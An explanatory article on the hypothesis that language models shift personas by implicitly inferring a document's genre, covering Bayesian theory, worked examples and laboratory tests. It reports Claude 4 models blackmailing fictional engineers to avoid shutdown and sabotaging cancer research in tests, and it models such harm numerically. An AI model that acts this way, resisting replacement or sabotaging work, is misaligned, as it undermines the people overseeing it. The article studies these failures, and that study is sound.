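# Implicit Bayesian inference over genre as an explanation of persona shifts in language models

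## The hypothesis and the ideas it rests on

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes change the character they speak as when the text around them changes. Implicit Bayesian inference over genre is a proposed explanation for this behavior. Under this hypothesis, the model uses clues in the text to work out what kind of document it is continuing, then produces what a character in that kind of document would say. "Implicit" means that no programmer wrote the inference into the model and that its output need not mention it. "Bayesian" refers to Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

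If someone in an ordinary support chat asks a chatbot, "What will you do if the engineers replace you tonight?", it will most likely reply as a courteous assistant, explaining that the decision belongs to its developer and offering more help. The same model may answer as a machine plotting to survive if the question comes after several pages about a company where an AI runs the email system, the chief engineer has a secret, and new software arrives at midnight.

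Anthropic saw something similar in its own tests, where its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mostly to gaps in safety training. It suggests that in situations the training did not cover, Claude treated the prompt as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and reverted to what it had earlier learned to expect of an AI in such a story.

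Words like "infer" and "expect" are shorthand here for how a model's probabilities depend on the text it is given. Using them does not imply that the model has experiences or intentions.

### From text prediction to the Assistant

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each possible next token. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe the task as finding which tokens are most likely to come next, assuming that the sequence comes from the same distribution as the public text of the internet. To produce a reply, software draws one token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The text given to the model at each step is called the context, or prompt.

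The model gets its probabilities from pretraining. Developers train it on an enormous body of text, including novels, screenplays, biographies, interviews and newspaper articles, and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce its errors in predicting each next token. The result is a base model, which continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* gives the example of the prompt "What's the capital of France?" A base model might continue by asking for the capitals of Germany, Italy and the UK, because its training data includes lists of quiz questions. If the same question is labelled as a user's turn and followed by the start of an assistant's turn, the text becomes a conversation with a helpful speaker, and the model supplies the answer.

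Post-training is the further training that turns a base model into a product. Developers train the model on sample conversations and on people's judgements of its replies; the latter is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Post-training produces the Assistant, the helpful character that the model voices by default. A character like this, with a consistent voice, traits and goals, is called a persona. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* treats the Assistant as a character in a story that the AI generates, and holds that post-training refines this character without changing its basic nature.

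While it processes a text, the network also computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. The weights stay the same between conversations, but the activations differ with every text, and researchers can search them for patterns that correspond to some property of the text or its speaker. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) extracted such patterns for a range of character types. Their paper, *The Assistant Axis*, describes models that can represent many personas but typically default to the Assistant.

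### Inferring a genre from evidence

Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in its odds form. A driver switches on the car radio in the middle of a programme and hears a man announce that a reactor has failed. It could be a news bulletin or a play. On this station at this hour bulletins outnumber plays nine to one, so her odds on a play start at 1 to 9. These are the prior odds. Then she notices ominous music under the voice. Suppose such music is thirty times as likely in a play as in a bulletin; this figure is the likelihood ratio. The rule is a multiplication:

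posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Her odds on a play become 30 to 9, a probability of about 77%. If she next hears footsteps, which are three times as likely in a play, the odds rise to 10 to 1, or about 91%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplications into additions, so each clue adds a fixed amount to the log-odds whatever the starting point. This is exact only if the clues are independent within each kind of programme. A bulletin that uses music is probably also more likely to use sound effects, and if so, the footsteps should multiply the odds by less than three.

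The genre-inference hypothesis holds that a language model does something similar with documents. It has three steps.

1. Pretraining on many kinds of document teaches the model a mixture of them. To predict recipes, court transcripts, support chats and science fiction equally well, the model has to learn what is typical of each kind and roughly how common each one is.
2. The context is evidence about which kind of document this is. A token that is likelier in one genre than in another shifts the odds between them, as the music did for the driver.
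3. The next words come from the weighted mixture. Each genre contributes its typical continuations in proportion to its current weight, so the character changes when the weights do.

As an invented example, suppose that at a given point an AI character in a thriller makes a threat 60% of the time, and the assistant in a support transcript does so 0.1% of the time. If the model gives the thriller a weight of 1% and the support transcript the rest, the chance of a threat is about 0.7%. If it gives the thriller 90%, the chance is about 54%. The model's picture of each genre is the same in both cases.

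The idea that a model infers a hidden property of the whole document comes from research on in-context learning, in which a prompt changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave GPT-3 the sentences "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", and the model rated "Polish" the most likely next word. They explain that encyclopedia biographies tend to give a person's name, then nationality, then occupation. A model that has learned this pattern can recognise it in the prompt, even though no biography jumps from Einstein to Gandhi. They call the unstated pattern a latent concept and prove that, under certain conditions, a good enough predictor will recover it from the examples. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024)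 takes a similar approach, in which the hidden variable can be anything from a writing style to the parameters of a numerical task.

Genre is a natural candidate for such a variable. But the proof covers an idealised case where simple random processes, called hidden Markov models, generate all the text, so it doesn't show whether real language models track genre.

Post-training is a further difficulty. Rigby, Saremi and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature in *The Storyteller in the Model* and favour the view that storytelling patterns in training text shape how models behave. But they concede that developers have repeatedly retrained deployed models on human judgements of good output, which makes it hard to trace any drift towards story patterns back to the stories. A defender of genre inference can reply that post-training acts as a very strong prior for the Assistant, which enough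 contrary context can still outweigh. That reply is a guess about what post-training does to a network, and it needs its own evidence.

### Genre, persona, role and instruction

Genre is the kind of text a passage belongs to, and a single genre can include many personas. A thriller set on a spaceship might contain a computer that lies to the crew, another that saves them and a bored technician. A persona can also fit more than one genre. A patient, polite assistant would fit equally well in a help-desk log and in the thriller's first chapter. Narrative role is a third concept, the part a character plays in the plot, such as the protagonist, antagonist or underdog of the archetypes that Rigby and colleagues discuss.

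Recognising a thriller does not explain why a model would speak as the villain. Shanahan and colleagues attribute this to familiar plots. The AI that attacks humans to protect itself is a stock character in science fiction, and a suitably prompted chatbot will start to play it, just as it will play the rejected lover when the conversation resembles a love triangle. The genre makes certain plots likely, the plot includes a part for a machine, and the prompt has already identified the speaker as a machine.

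Kutasov and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4 through a scenario that tested whether it would sabotage cancer research, and varied the name of the AI in the story. The model misbehaved significantly more often under randomly chosen names than under the name Claude, though the rate for Claude was still quite high. They take this as a sign that the model behaves worse when it detaches from the character that safety training built. That seems right, but the story and presumably its genre were the same in every version, so the result is better evidence that context selects the persona than that genre does.

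Obeying an explicit instruction can also look like genre inference. If a user writes "Pretend to be a rogue AI", a model can comply just as it would with a request to translate a paragraph, because post-training rewards doing what users ask. Genre inference is meant to explain persona shifts that nobody asked for. Shanahan and colleagues describe how these can happen in a chatbot that starts from a hidden preamble describing its character. The conversation extends that brief description and can overwrite it, so a user may coax the chatbot into a quite different role "deliberately or unwittingly". The unwitting cases are the relevant ones here. The boundary between obedience and genre inference is not perfectly sharp, because an instruction is also text that changes the probabilities of what comes next. An experimenter can get around this by keeping the instructions fixed and changing only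 the setting. If the persona still changes, obedience alone cannot explain it.

### Simulators, agent models and role play

The hypothesis grew out of three pieces of writing that appeared within a year. The first, an essay called "Simulators", was published in September 2022 by a writer using the name janus. It describes a model like GPT as a simulator and the characters in its output as simulacra, which exist only while the simulator is running them. Earlier writers on AI safety had sorted imagined systems into agents that pursue goals, genies that follow orders and oracles that answer questions. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, janus argued that models like GPT are none of these.

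In December of that year, the MIT computer scientist Jacob Andreas made a related argument in *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022). He argued that a model predicting the next word can infer properties of whoever is likely to have written the text so far, and that these inferences then shape what it generates. To test this on a toy case, he imagined an encyclopedia written by three kinds of author. One kind believes a set of statements A, another believes a different set B, and the third believes everything in both, including the contradictions. He generated 10,000 short articles, each by a single author, and trained a small neural network on them without telling it who wrote what. Of the articles the network then produced, 31% were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author and the remaining 36% only with an author who believes everything, close to the equal thirds in the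 training data. Although the encyclopedia as a whole contradicted itself, the network had learned that each article has one author.

Andreas also noted that a model does not begin committed to any set of beliefs. Information about the speaker enters the context gradually, and partly by chance, as the model samples each token. This matters for persona shifts because the model's own words become evidence about the speaker. If it happens to produce one sinister sentence, a sinister speaker becomes more probable in the next.

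He did not claim that large models do this reliably. He quotes a GPT-3 model that was given "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died" and continued it in a way no coherent author would, repeating the sentence and then explaining that the narrator's mother always used to make it for him.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds combined the two ideas in May 2023. They compare a chatbot to an improvising actor, who has no script and settles into a part as the scene goes on. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that says "I'm thinking of an object" hasn't picked one, as a person would have. It generates answers that fit its earlier answers, and if the user asks it to regenerate the final reveal, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. They suggest that a chatbot likewise keeps a distribution over the characters that fit the conversation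 so far, narrowing it as the conversation proceeds but never committing to one character.

The genre-inference hypothesis is close to these ideas but has a different hidden variable. In Andreas's experiment the hidden variable is the author, and in the role-play paper it is the character. Neither work tested the claim that it is the type of document. Shanahan and colleagues were also writing about base models, so applying their account to a post-trained Assistant is a further step.

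### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that a model "infers the genre" may mean any of three things, and they call for different evidence.

The weakest version of the hypothesis is a claim about behaviour: the model's output changes as it would if the model were updating on genre. Prompts and replies are enough to test this. Shanahan and colleagues claim no more than this for characters, and say they take no position on whether the network represents its simulacra internally. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports a result of roughly this type. It uses text that a model had generated in some role and measures a model's surprise, meaning how improbable the model rated each token. With a plain prompt, surprise was high at first and fell as the text went on. With a prompt describing the matching persona, it was low from the start. A reader who expected the Assistant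 and gradually recognised someone else would show the same pattern, although the paper labels the Bayesian reading speculative.

Other mechanisms can produce the same curve, because anything that adapts to recent wording will predict a text better as it goes on. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, a survey by Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023), covers the Bayesian account alongside explanations based on regression, on a process resembling gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts weights in training), and on induction heads, which are network components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token sequence and copy what followed it. A model that only copied the tone of the last few pages could be mistaken for one that had recognised a thriller.

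A stronger claim is that the model holds an internal estimate of genre in its activations. In Andreas's toy network, a linear classifier given only the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article identified the type of author 98% of the time. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (Liu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) found components in three larger models, GPT-2-Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, whose activity rises and falls with how story-like a text is. This result is coarser, because such a measure need not distinguish a thriller from a fairy tale. Finding a quantity in the activations also does not prove that the model uses it.

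The strongest claim, and the one most people mean when they explain a persona shift by genre, is that a model's internal estimate of genre causes the shift. Testing this requires changing the estimate directly while keeping the prompt the same. Andreas did this on a small scale. When he set his network's starting state to the average for A authors, 89% of the statements it generated were A statements. Liu and colleagues disabled sets of the components they had found, which hurt the models' predictions more on highly narrative texts than on others and made the models' open-ended writing less story-like. So something in these networks that tracks narrative does affect the text. But neither experiment changed a model's estimate of genre and then checked whether another character replaced the Assistant. The influence could also run the other way. The model might first settle on a hostile speaker,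 perhaps because of a single phrase, and the rest of the thriller might follow from that.

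## Theory: from a document's hidden type to the voice of its characters

The mathematics behind the genre-inference hypothesis comes from a proof by Xie and colleagues about documents governed by a hidden concept. The proof does not involve characters, but it explains why a model trained only to predict the next token might act as if it had identified the kind of text it was given.

### A hidden concept behind each document

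Xie and colleagues start from an imaginary process that generates documents. It draws a concept θ from a family Θ with probability p(θ), then generates the whole document with that concept fixed. Each concept is a hidden Markov model, which moves at random through a series of states. The current state sets the odds for the next one, and each state produces a token. A reader sees only the tokens. For biographies, the concept is the table of probabilities for moving between name, nationality and occupation. Another concept could use the same words but move from a nationality to a capital city instead.

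Someone who knew the concept could predict the next token from that concept's own table. Someone who does not know it has to average the predictions of all the concepts, giving each one a weight equal to its posterior probability:

p(next | context) = ∫ p(next | θ, context) p(θ | context) dθ

The integral sign stands for a weighted sum over every concept in the family. Statisticians call the result the posterior predictive distribution.

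Training pushes a language model towards this average because it minimises log loss, which is larger the less probability the model gave to the token that came next. Feder and Urbanke (2026) point out in *Learning Source Structure* that no predictor seeing the same tokens can have a lower expected log loss than the Bayesian average, provided the sequences come from the assumed family and prior. The network can approximate the average without a list of concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this process amortised Bayesian inference. The model learns to infer during pretraining, and afterwards it "does not explicitly run Bayes' rule over a written-down prior".

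### Why one concept wins

Suppose a prompt contains n examples, each k tokens long, separated by a delimiter such as a line break. In an example such as "Albert Einstein was German", the last token is the answer. All the examples come from one concept, θ₀. Xie and colleagues want to show that a good predictor will end up using θ₀.

By Bayes' rule, the weight of any concept θ is proportional to its prior times the probability it gives to the prompt. Only relative weights matter, so they divide everything by the probability of the prompt under θ₀. The weight of θ is then proportional to

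p(θ) × exp(n · rₙ(θ)), where rₙ(θ) = (1/n) log [p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ₀)]

rₙ(θ) is how much better or worse θ fits the prompt than θ₀ does, averaged over the examples. It is zero for θ₀, so the exponential equals 1 at any prompt length. For another θ whose rₙ settles at a negative value, the exponential shrinks with every example. If that value is −0.5, the factor is about 0.007 after ten examples and 0.00005 after twenty. A θ that began with a hundred times the prior weight of θ₀ would have less weight than θ₀ by the tenth example, and less than half a percent of θ₀'s weight by the twentieth.

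The hard part is showing that rₙ really does turn negative. Every join between examples, such as the jump from Einstein to Gandhi, is improbable under all the concepts, including the right one, and a wrong concept might happen to tolerate the joins better. Xie and colleagues deal with this through a condition they call distinguishability. It holds if, for every rival θ,

KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KLₖ > ε(start) + ε(delimiter)

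Each KL term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it roughly measures how strongly the token at that position favours θ₀ over θ on average. The right-hand side bounds the misleading evidence that can come from the joins between examples. Its first term is larger when some hidden states are very unlikely to begin a document, and its second is larger when the delimiter could be more probable under a rival concept than under θ₀. The evidence inside each example has to exceed this bound. Longer examples increase the left side without changing the right, so they make the condition easier to meet.

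If the condition holds, the predictor's most probable next token converges to the most probable one under θ₀ as the number of examples, k, grows. Rivals that fail the condition must make predictions similar to those of θ₀, and Xie and colleagues show under further assumptions that the extra error in this case falls roughly in proportion to 1/k.

The proof mainly assumes that the pretraining text is a mixture of hidden Markov models, that the language model fits that mixture exactly, and that θ₀ belongs to the family Θ. No commercial chatbot meets the first two assumptions, and nobody can check whether one meets the third. The conclusion also concerns only the most probable next token. If a model makes a threat in 2% of conversations, the threat is never the most probable continuation, so the theorem would not cover it even if all three assumptions held.

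### A test on synthetic text

Trained networks fit their data imperfectly, so Xie and colleagues built a small artificial dataset, GINC (Generative IN-Context learning), to test whether they behave as the proof predicts. It contains 1,000 documents of 10,240 tokens, each generated by one of five concepts chosen with equal probability. At every step, the hidden state combines one of ten entities, such as a person, with one of ten properties, such as nationality, and a table shared by all five concepts maps the pair to a token. The entity tends to stay the same from one token to the next, while the concept determines how the property changes. The concepts share one vocabulary and differ only in which property tends to follow which. Genres are partly like this, since a thriller and an incident report can use much the same words in a different order.

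They trained two types of network on GINC: transformers, the design behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The test prompts contained up to 64 examples of 3 to 10 tokens each. The right answer was always the most probable token under the prompt's concept, so a perfect predictor would score 100%. Accuracy rose with both the number of examples and their length, as expected from the theory. On the longest prompts, with a 50-token vocabulary, a 4-layer transformer scored 60%, a 12-layer one 81%, a 16-layer one 85% and the LSTM 96%. With a 150-token vocabulary, all four scored above 92%, probably because a larger vocabulary makes it easier to tell which hidden state produced a token.

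Xie and colleagues then removed the concept structure to see what it contributed. They trained a 4-layer transformer on documents from a single concept, and its accuracy stayed flat however many examples the prompt contained. They trained another on text with random transitions, which included every possible move from one token to another, but it also failed to learn from the prompt. Varied text was not enough, because each document also had to stick to one concept. This result bears most directly on genre inference because it links the ability to infer from context with consistent document types in the training text.

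In a third test, the prompts came from five concepts absent from the training data, and in-context learning failed again. By analogy, a model could not infer a genre that its training text lacked. But the test used only five concepts, and a large model might assemble an unfamiliar genre from parts of familiar ones. Xie and colleagues similarly speculate that a model could separate a text's subject from its structure and recombine the two.

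When Xie and colleagues put the same four examples in all 24 possible orders, their trained transformer's accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points. Under Bayes' rule, the order of independent evidence doesn't affect the conclusion, so a spread that large probably means the transformer approximates the rule poorly.

They also ran a small experiment in which GPT-3 had to complete passages. With five short examples in the prompt, it scored 69.8%. Repeating them left the score almost unchanged at 69.6%, while using ten different examples raised it to 71.4%. A Bayesian reader would behave in the same way, because a second copy of a document gives no new evidence about where it came from. However, the differences are too small to be strong evidence.

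### Relaxing the assumptions

Later theorists have relaxed each of the three assumptions, though mostly in settings that are just as artificial. The assumption of hidden Markov models turns out to matter least. In their survey, Zhou and colleagues describe a proof by Wies and others that assumes only a mixture of distinguishable tasks, each with some minimum probability, and a theory by Jiang that covers a broad class of sparse distributions. They also caution that the Bayesian results as a group come from simplified networks and controlled synthetic data.

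The closest result to a hierarchy of genres and roles is by Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*. In their setting, a process first picks a type of task, such as fitting straight lines or fitting curves. It then picks one particular function of that type and produces noisy examples of it. They prove a limit on the prediction error that comes from not knowing the type. One part of this limit is proportional to

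((1 − α) / α) × exp(−Dk/2)

Here α is the prior probability of the true type, k is now the number of examples, and D is the average evidence each example provides against the closest rival type. The first factor is the prior odds against the true type, and the number of examples needed for the exponential to outweigh it grows with the logarithm of those odds. The logarithm is about 4.6 for a prior of 0.01 and about 9.2 for a prior of 0.0001, so a type a hundred times rarer needs only about twice as many examples.

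Wakayama and Suzuki also trained a GPT-2-style network on a mixture of linear and non-linear tasks whose exact Bayesian answer they could calculate. The network's errors closely followed those of the exact answer, and after a few examples they approached the errors of a predictor that knew the type from the start. However, these tasks involve numbers in no particular order, whereas much of a story's meaning depends on the order of its events.

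A deeper problem is the assumption that the true concept belongs to the family. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*, distinguish between skill recognition, in which a model selects a pattern it learned in pretraining, and skill learning, in which it works out a new pattern from the prompt. In experiments they cite by Raventós and colleagues, networks trained on a small set of linear functions acted like a Bayesian choosing among that set, while networks trained on a larger set could also fit new functions. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) interprets these experiments as a sign that the diversity of the training tasks decides which prior a network follows. Large language models learn from extremely diverse text, so they may be doing something more flexible than choosing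 from the fixed list of genres that the simplest form of the hypothesis assumes.

Feder and Urbanke measured how close trained transformers come to the exact Bayesian predictor, in bits per token, instead of assuming a perfect fit. In one experiment they trained on an equal, unlabelled mix of three families of random sequences, so a good predictor had to infer the family from the tokens. After four tokens, four-layer networks were within about 0.005 bits of the exact prediction. Network size and training mattered much more when a family's structure was hard to see in the tokens. On one such family, the lowest possible excess loss over a predictor with full knowledge was 0.038 bits after 1,024 tokens. Eight-layer networks with extra training reached 0.040. Two-layer networks reached only about 0.14, slightly worse than the 0.124 of a predictor that ignored the hidden structure.

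Feder and Urbanke also tested what happens when the true source lies outside the training family, by scrambling the labels in sequences of a familiar type. The exact Bayesian predictor can only match such a sequence to the closest type in the training family, so it keeps making errors however long the sequence is. They calculated in advance that this would give a loss of 2.237 bits per token, and the network's loss was 2.309. Like the exact predictor, the network treated the unfamiliar sequences as the closest familiar type. If large models do the same, they might treat instructions to an AI agent that mix invented colleagues, office emails and looming deadlines as fiction. This is a conjecture, since Feder and Urbanke worked only with random sequences.

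### Adding the characters

A persona shift involves a character as well as a kind of document, so the formula needs a second hidden variable. Let g stand for the genre and r for the role that the next speaker plays in it. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* replaces the integral with a sum over separate possibilities, which suits genres and roles. With both variables the prediction becomes

p(next | context) = Σ_g Σ_r p(next | g, r, context) × p(r | g, context) × p(g | context)

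The last factor is the model's posterior over genres. The middle factor is the probability that, in a given genre, this speaker has a given role, such as the rogue machine in a thriller. The first factor is the probability of what a character in that role would say next.

This extends the model that Xie and colleagues analysed, but it is not a proved result. The equation itself follows from the laws of probability, which let us split any prediction over hidden variables in this way. Whether a large language model computes anything resembling the three factors is an open empirical question. *R²A* (2026) uses a similar decomposition for the role level alone. It treats persona as a hidden state that depends on the task and a description of the character, and that shapes the whole output.

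Stories should be easier in one way than the prompts Xie and colleagues studied, because most of the difficulty in their proof comes from the joins between unrelated examples, and a story usually has few of them. They are also harder in one way, because the two hidden variables, genre and role, provide evidence about each other. A menacing line from the machine makes the villain role more probable, which makes a thriller more probable too, since villains are more common in thrillers than in support chats.

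### A worked example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a model begins with a prior of 0.01 on "AI thriller" and 0.99 on "assistant transcript", and then reads four details that are each more likely in a thriller. Suppose also that, given the chance, a machine in the thriller commits a harmful act with probability 0.7 and an assistant in a transcript does so with probability 0.001.

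| Detail in the text | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a thriller | Probability of a harmful act |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0.01 | 0.008 |
| An AI manages the company's email | 5 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| The chief engineer has a secret | 10 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| New software will replace the AI at midnight | 4 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Nobody else can be reached | 3 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

The four ratios multiply to 600. The prior odds of 1 to 99 therefore become about 6 to 1, a probability of 0.86. The chance of harm is then 0.86 × 0.7 plus 0.14 × 0.001, or about 0.60.

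If post-training lowered the thriller's prior to 0.0001, the same four details would bring its probability to only about 0.06 and the chance of harm to about 0.04.

Alternatively, the prior could stay at 0.01 while the machines in the thriller become better behaved. The 0.7 could be an average over two roles, a rogue machine that does harm 90% of the time and a loyal one that does harm 10% of the time, with a three-in-four chance that the speaker is the rogue. If that chance drops to one in eight, the average falls to 0.2. The model still assigns a probability of 0.86 to being in a thriller, but the overall chance of harm is now about 0.17.

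Both changes make the model safer on this prompt, but their effects differ as the text gets longer. If the prior on thrillers is lower, enough further evidence of a thriller can still raise the chance of harm towards 0.7, whereas if the machines in thrillers behave better, that chance never exceeds 0.2.

The example overstates the evidence because real cues tend to occur together, like the music and footsteps in the radio play. A thriller writer who gives the engineer a secret is also likely to isolate her and set a deadline, and so is someone writing a realistic case study about blackmail. If the last two details have likelihood ratios of only 1.5 and 1.2 once the first two are known, the combined ratio falls from 600 to 90. The probability of a thriller is then about 0.48, and the chance of harm about a third.

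### What the hypothesis predicts

If a model's behaviour follows this arithmetic, persona shift plotted against the amount of evidence should form an S-shaped curve. Evidence adds to the log-odds at a steady rate, but the same increase in log-odds changes a probability much more in the middle of the range than at the ends. A detail with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises the probability of a thriller from 1% to about 4%, from 50% to 80%, or from 99% to 99.7%. A model could therefore show no visible change for several pages and then change persona within a few sentences.

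Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, express the same idea as a formula for a prompt with N examples of a persona:

log-odds of the persona = b + γ × N^c

Here b is the prior log-odds, γ is the strength of the evidence, and c is a number below 1 that makes each extra example count for less than the one before. Correlated evidence would produce these diminishing returns. Under the formula, the persona overtakes the alternative when N^c equals −b/γ. The location of the curve is more informative than its S shape, which is weak support on its own because many processes start slowly, speed up and then level off.

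The curve's location should depend on the prior. A persona that is less probable at the outset should take more evidence to bring out, and in Bigelow and colleagues' formula the number of examples needed grows faster than in proportion to the prior log-odds against the persona. If c is one half, doubling those log-odds quadruples the number of examples. Anything that changes the prior, such as further training or a line of text naming the genre, should move the whole curve left or right without changing its shape.

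The hypothesis also predicts that a shift will spread to traits the context never showed. Suppose a prompt contains several cold, manipulative remarks by an AI and no mention of whether it wants to survive. A model that only copied recent wording would keep producing cold, manipulative remarks, but a model that had inferred a villain would also become more likely to resist a shutdown, because the villains in its training text do both. This prediction distinguishes the hypothesis from copying better than the S-shaped curve does. It is less useful for distinguishing the hypothesis from word association, which might link manipulation to survival without the model inferring a character or genre.

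A related prediction is explaining away, in which evidence counts for less when something else accounts for it. A gothic paragraph is normally good evidence of a gothic story, but it is poor evidence if the user has just asked for help proofreading a gothic novel, because the paragraph would then be nearly as likely in an ordinary assistant transcript. For example, a paragraph with a probability of 0.5 in a gothic story and 0.05 in a transcript has a likelihood ratio of 10. If the proofreading request raises the second probability to 0.4, the ratio drops to 1.25. Inoculation prompting may work for the same reason. In this training method, the prompt openly requests the bad behaviour so that the behaviour reveals less about the model's character.

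Finally, counter-evidence should reverse a shift. In the worked example, the four details could be followed by a page of routine server logs. If that page is twenty times as likely in a real transcript as in a thriller, the probability of a thriller falls from 0.86 to about 0.23, and the chance of harm falls to about 0.16. If the model has already made a threat, the logs have to outweigh the threat as well.

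Reversal may also be slow if a model has learned that documents seldom change type. Feder and Urbanke trained networks on sequences whose rules never changed, and tested them on sequences that switched to new rules after 256 tokens. Neither the networks nor the exact Bayesian predictor was told about the switch. When two independent parts of the rules changed, the calculated extra loss at the 1,024-token mark was 0.345 bits, and the measured extra loss was 0.350. Evidence from before the switch was still making predictions worse long after it had stopped being relevant. Real documents do change type, as when an assistant finishes a story and returns to answering questions, so a large model may have learned to discount old evidence faster than these networks did.

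### When the hypothesis predicts nothing

All of these predictions depend on fixing the priors and likelihoods before looking at the result. Suppose a real model given the four-detail prompt does harm 60% of the time. A defender of the hypothesis can say that the thriller's prior was 0.01. If the rate is 4%, they can say the prior was 0.0001, and if it is 17%, that the model expects machines in thrillers to be mostly loyal. If the priors and likelihoods can be chosen afterwards, the account fits every rate from 0.1% to 70%, so none of those results can count in its favour. More measurements of the same prompt do not help, because the prior and the evidence enter the log-odds as a sum. Making the prior odds a hundred times lower and the cues together a hundred times stronger leaves the predicted behaviour exactly the same.

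Defenders of the hypothesis can also adjust the list of genres. If a model behaves well in the middle of an obvious thriller, they can say that it recognised a safety test, which is another kind of document. The two-level formula doesn't rule anything out either, because any distribution over texts can be written as a mixture of hidden types, if only by treating every text as its own type. The hypothesis makes testable predictions only when it names a modest number of genres and ties each one to continuations that somebody can check.

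In artificial settings, researchers generate the data themselves, so they can set the probabilities used in the Bayesian calculation. Feder and Urbanke trained one network on sequences of coin flips whose bias was always 0.2 or 0.8, and another on flips with any bias from 0 to 1. On sequences with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, an exact Bayesian predictor that considers only those two biases outperforms one that allows any bias by 2.290 bits over 256 flips. The first network outperformed the second by 2.293 bits. The Bayesian account had no free parameter to adjust, so a clear mismatch would have counted against it.

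*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) notes that a pretrained model has no known prior over personas and no exact posterior to compare it with. As a result, according to *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), earlier studies of ordinary language could not tell real Bayesian computation from learned shortcuts or memorised templates.

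One partial remedy is to fit the prior to a model's answers under some conditions and check it against held-out conditions, as Bigelow and colleagues do. Their test distinguishes one persona from its absence, so it doesn't show whether the persona comes from an inferred genre.

Another remedy is to measure the likelihoods directly. An experimenter could give a base model a heading that announces a thriller, record the probability it assigns to each of the four details, and repeat this with a heading that announces a support transcript. The ratios of those probabilities would be likelihood ratios obtained without reference to harmful behaviour. Presenting the details in sequence would also capture the correlations between them. The experimenter would still have to estimate the prior separately, and a post-trained model might weigh the details differently from its base model.

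## Laboratory tests of whether models update on context as Bayes' rule says

The genre-inference hypothesis assumes that a language model revises its probabilities roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Most tests of this assumption use coin tosses, lists of numbers or quiz questions instead of personas, because researchers can calculate the correct answer and compare it with the model's. Bigelow and colleagues later applied the same approach to personas.

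### The martingale test

Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias three times and gets two heads. If she began with no view about the bias, Bayes' rule puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 3/5, or 60%, which is the number of heads plus one, divided by the number of tosses plus two. She then imagines the fourth toss, with a 60% chance of heads. If she imagines heads, her forecast for the fifth toss rises to 4/6, about 67%. If she imagines tails, it falls to 3/6, or 50%. The weighted average of the two is still 60%. Imagined tosses contain no information about the coin, so they can't change her forecast on average. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale.

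Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, turned this property into a test. A language model can imagine tosses by generating them and then reading its own output as context. After n observations, the property requires the model to give any outcome z the same probability on the next observation as on a later one:

p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | first n observations) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | first n observations)

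To test whether models update as Bayes' rule says, Falck and colleagues had them generate many continuations and checked whether the average outcome drifted along the way. A model that drifts has changed its forecast based only on its own output. They call these changes "introspective hallucinations".

The test is informative because of a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti. Data are exchangeable if their order doesn't affect their probability, as with tosses of one coin. De Finetti proved that, under mild conditions, a predictor treats data as exchangeable exactly when its predictions match Bayesian inference about some hidden parameter. Every such predictor has the martingale property, so a model that lacks it on coin tosses isn't doing Bayesian inference about an ordinary coin. A model that has the property might still fail in other ways.

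Falck and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. In the coin experiment, a model saw 50 tosses of a coin that landed on one side 30%, 50% or 70% of the time, and then generated 25 or 100 more. The researchers ran a true Bayesian predictor through the same procedure to find the range of variation expected by chance. Over 25 tosses, most models stayed within that range, with GPT-4 the main exception. Deviations were more frequent over 100 tosses.

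Two other kinds of data gave worse results. With numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1, every reported model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed after seeing 100 numbers and generating 50. A third experiment used text records of whether each patient had a symptom and a disease, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed.

Falck and colleagues also checked how fast uncertainty shrinks. With four times as many tosses, a Bayesian's uncertainty about a coin's bias should roughly halve. The uncertainty of Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than that, while the largest GPT-3 and Mistral-7B came closer to the Bayesian rate. They conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

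The drift over long samples is the weakest part of Falck and colleagues' case, for a reason they give themselves. If a model had a 1% chance at each toss of slipping out of the task, perhaps by starting to answer as if in a conversation, the chance of at least one slip would be 22% over 25 tosses and 63% over 100. Long samples would fail the test even if the model updated perfectly until the slip, so Falck and colleagues rely mainly on short ones.

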